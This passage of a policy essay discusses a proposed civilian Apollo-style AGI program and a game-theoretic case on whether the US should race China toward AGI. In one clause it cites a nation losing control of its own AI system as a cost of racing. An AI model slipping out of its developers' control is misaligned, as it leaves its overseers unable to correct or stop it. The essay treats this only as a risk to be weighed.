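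The case for a national program is strongest when its supporters do not present it as a race. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) proposes a public, civilian program modeled on Apollo. It would develop uses of AI with measurable benefits, in areas such as education and health care, and fund safety research and technical approaches that companies neglect. Chessen and Martell argue that secrecy would make the public distrust AI, as they think the link with weapons did with nuclear power. Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost about 0.4% of national income a year, which would be roughly $100 billion today.

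The plan adopts Apollo's openness, but it has seven objectives instead of one, including energy supply, a national data system and diplomacy with China. It would therefore be about as exposed to spreading and widening aims as Genesis is. Officials could still test individual uses of AI well, for example by comparing children's reading in schools that have a tutoring program with reading in schools that do not.

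Supporters of racing reply that the United States cannot choose restraint alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this argument as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country appears to do better by racing, whatever the other does. If neither country races, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

They object that this leaves out dangers the winner would also face, such as losing control of its own system. Suppose those dangers take 1.5 off a country's payoff whenever it races. Racing alone now brings 2.5, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint. Racing against a rival that is also racing brings 0.5, which is still more than the 0 from holding back while the rival races. So a country should race only if it expects the other to. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence,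 and that an American sprint could change this.

The size of the dangers is a matter of judgment, and a government that puts them at 0.5 instead of 1.5 should still race. Even a government that accepts 1.5 needs to know what its rival is doing, so Hastings-Woodhouse's verification project is worth funding before anyone decides whether to build AGI.
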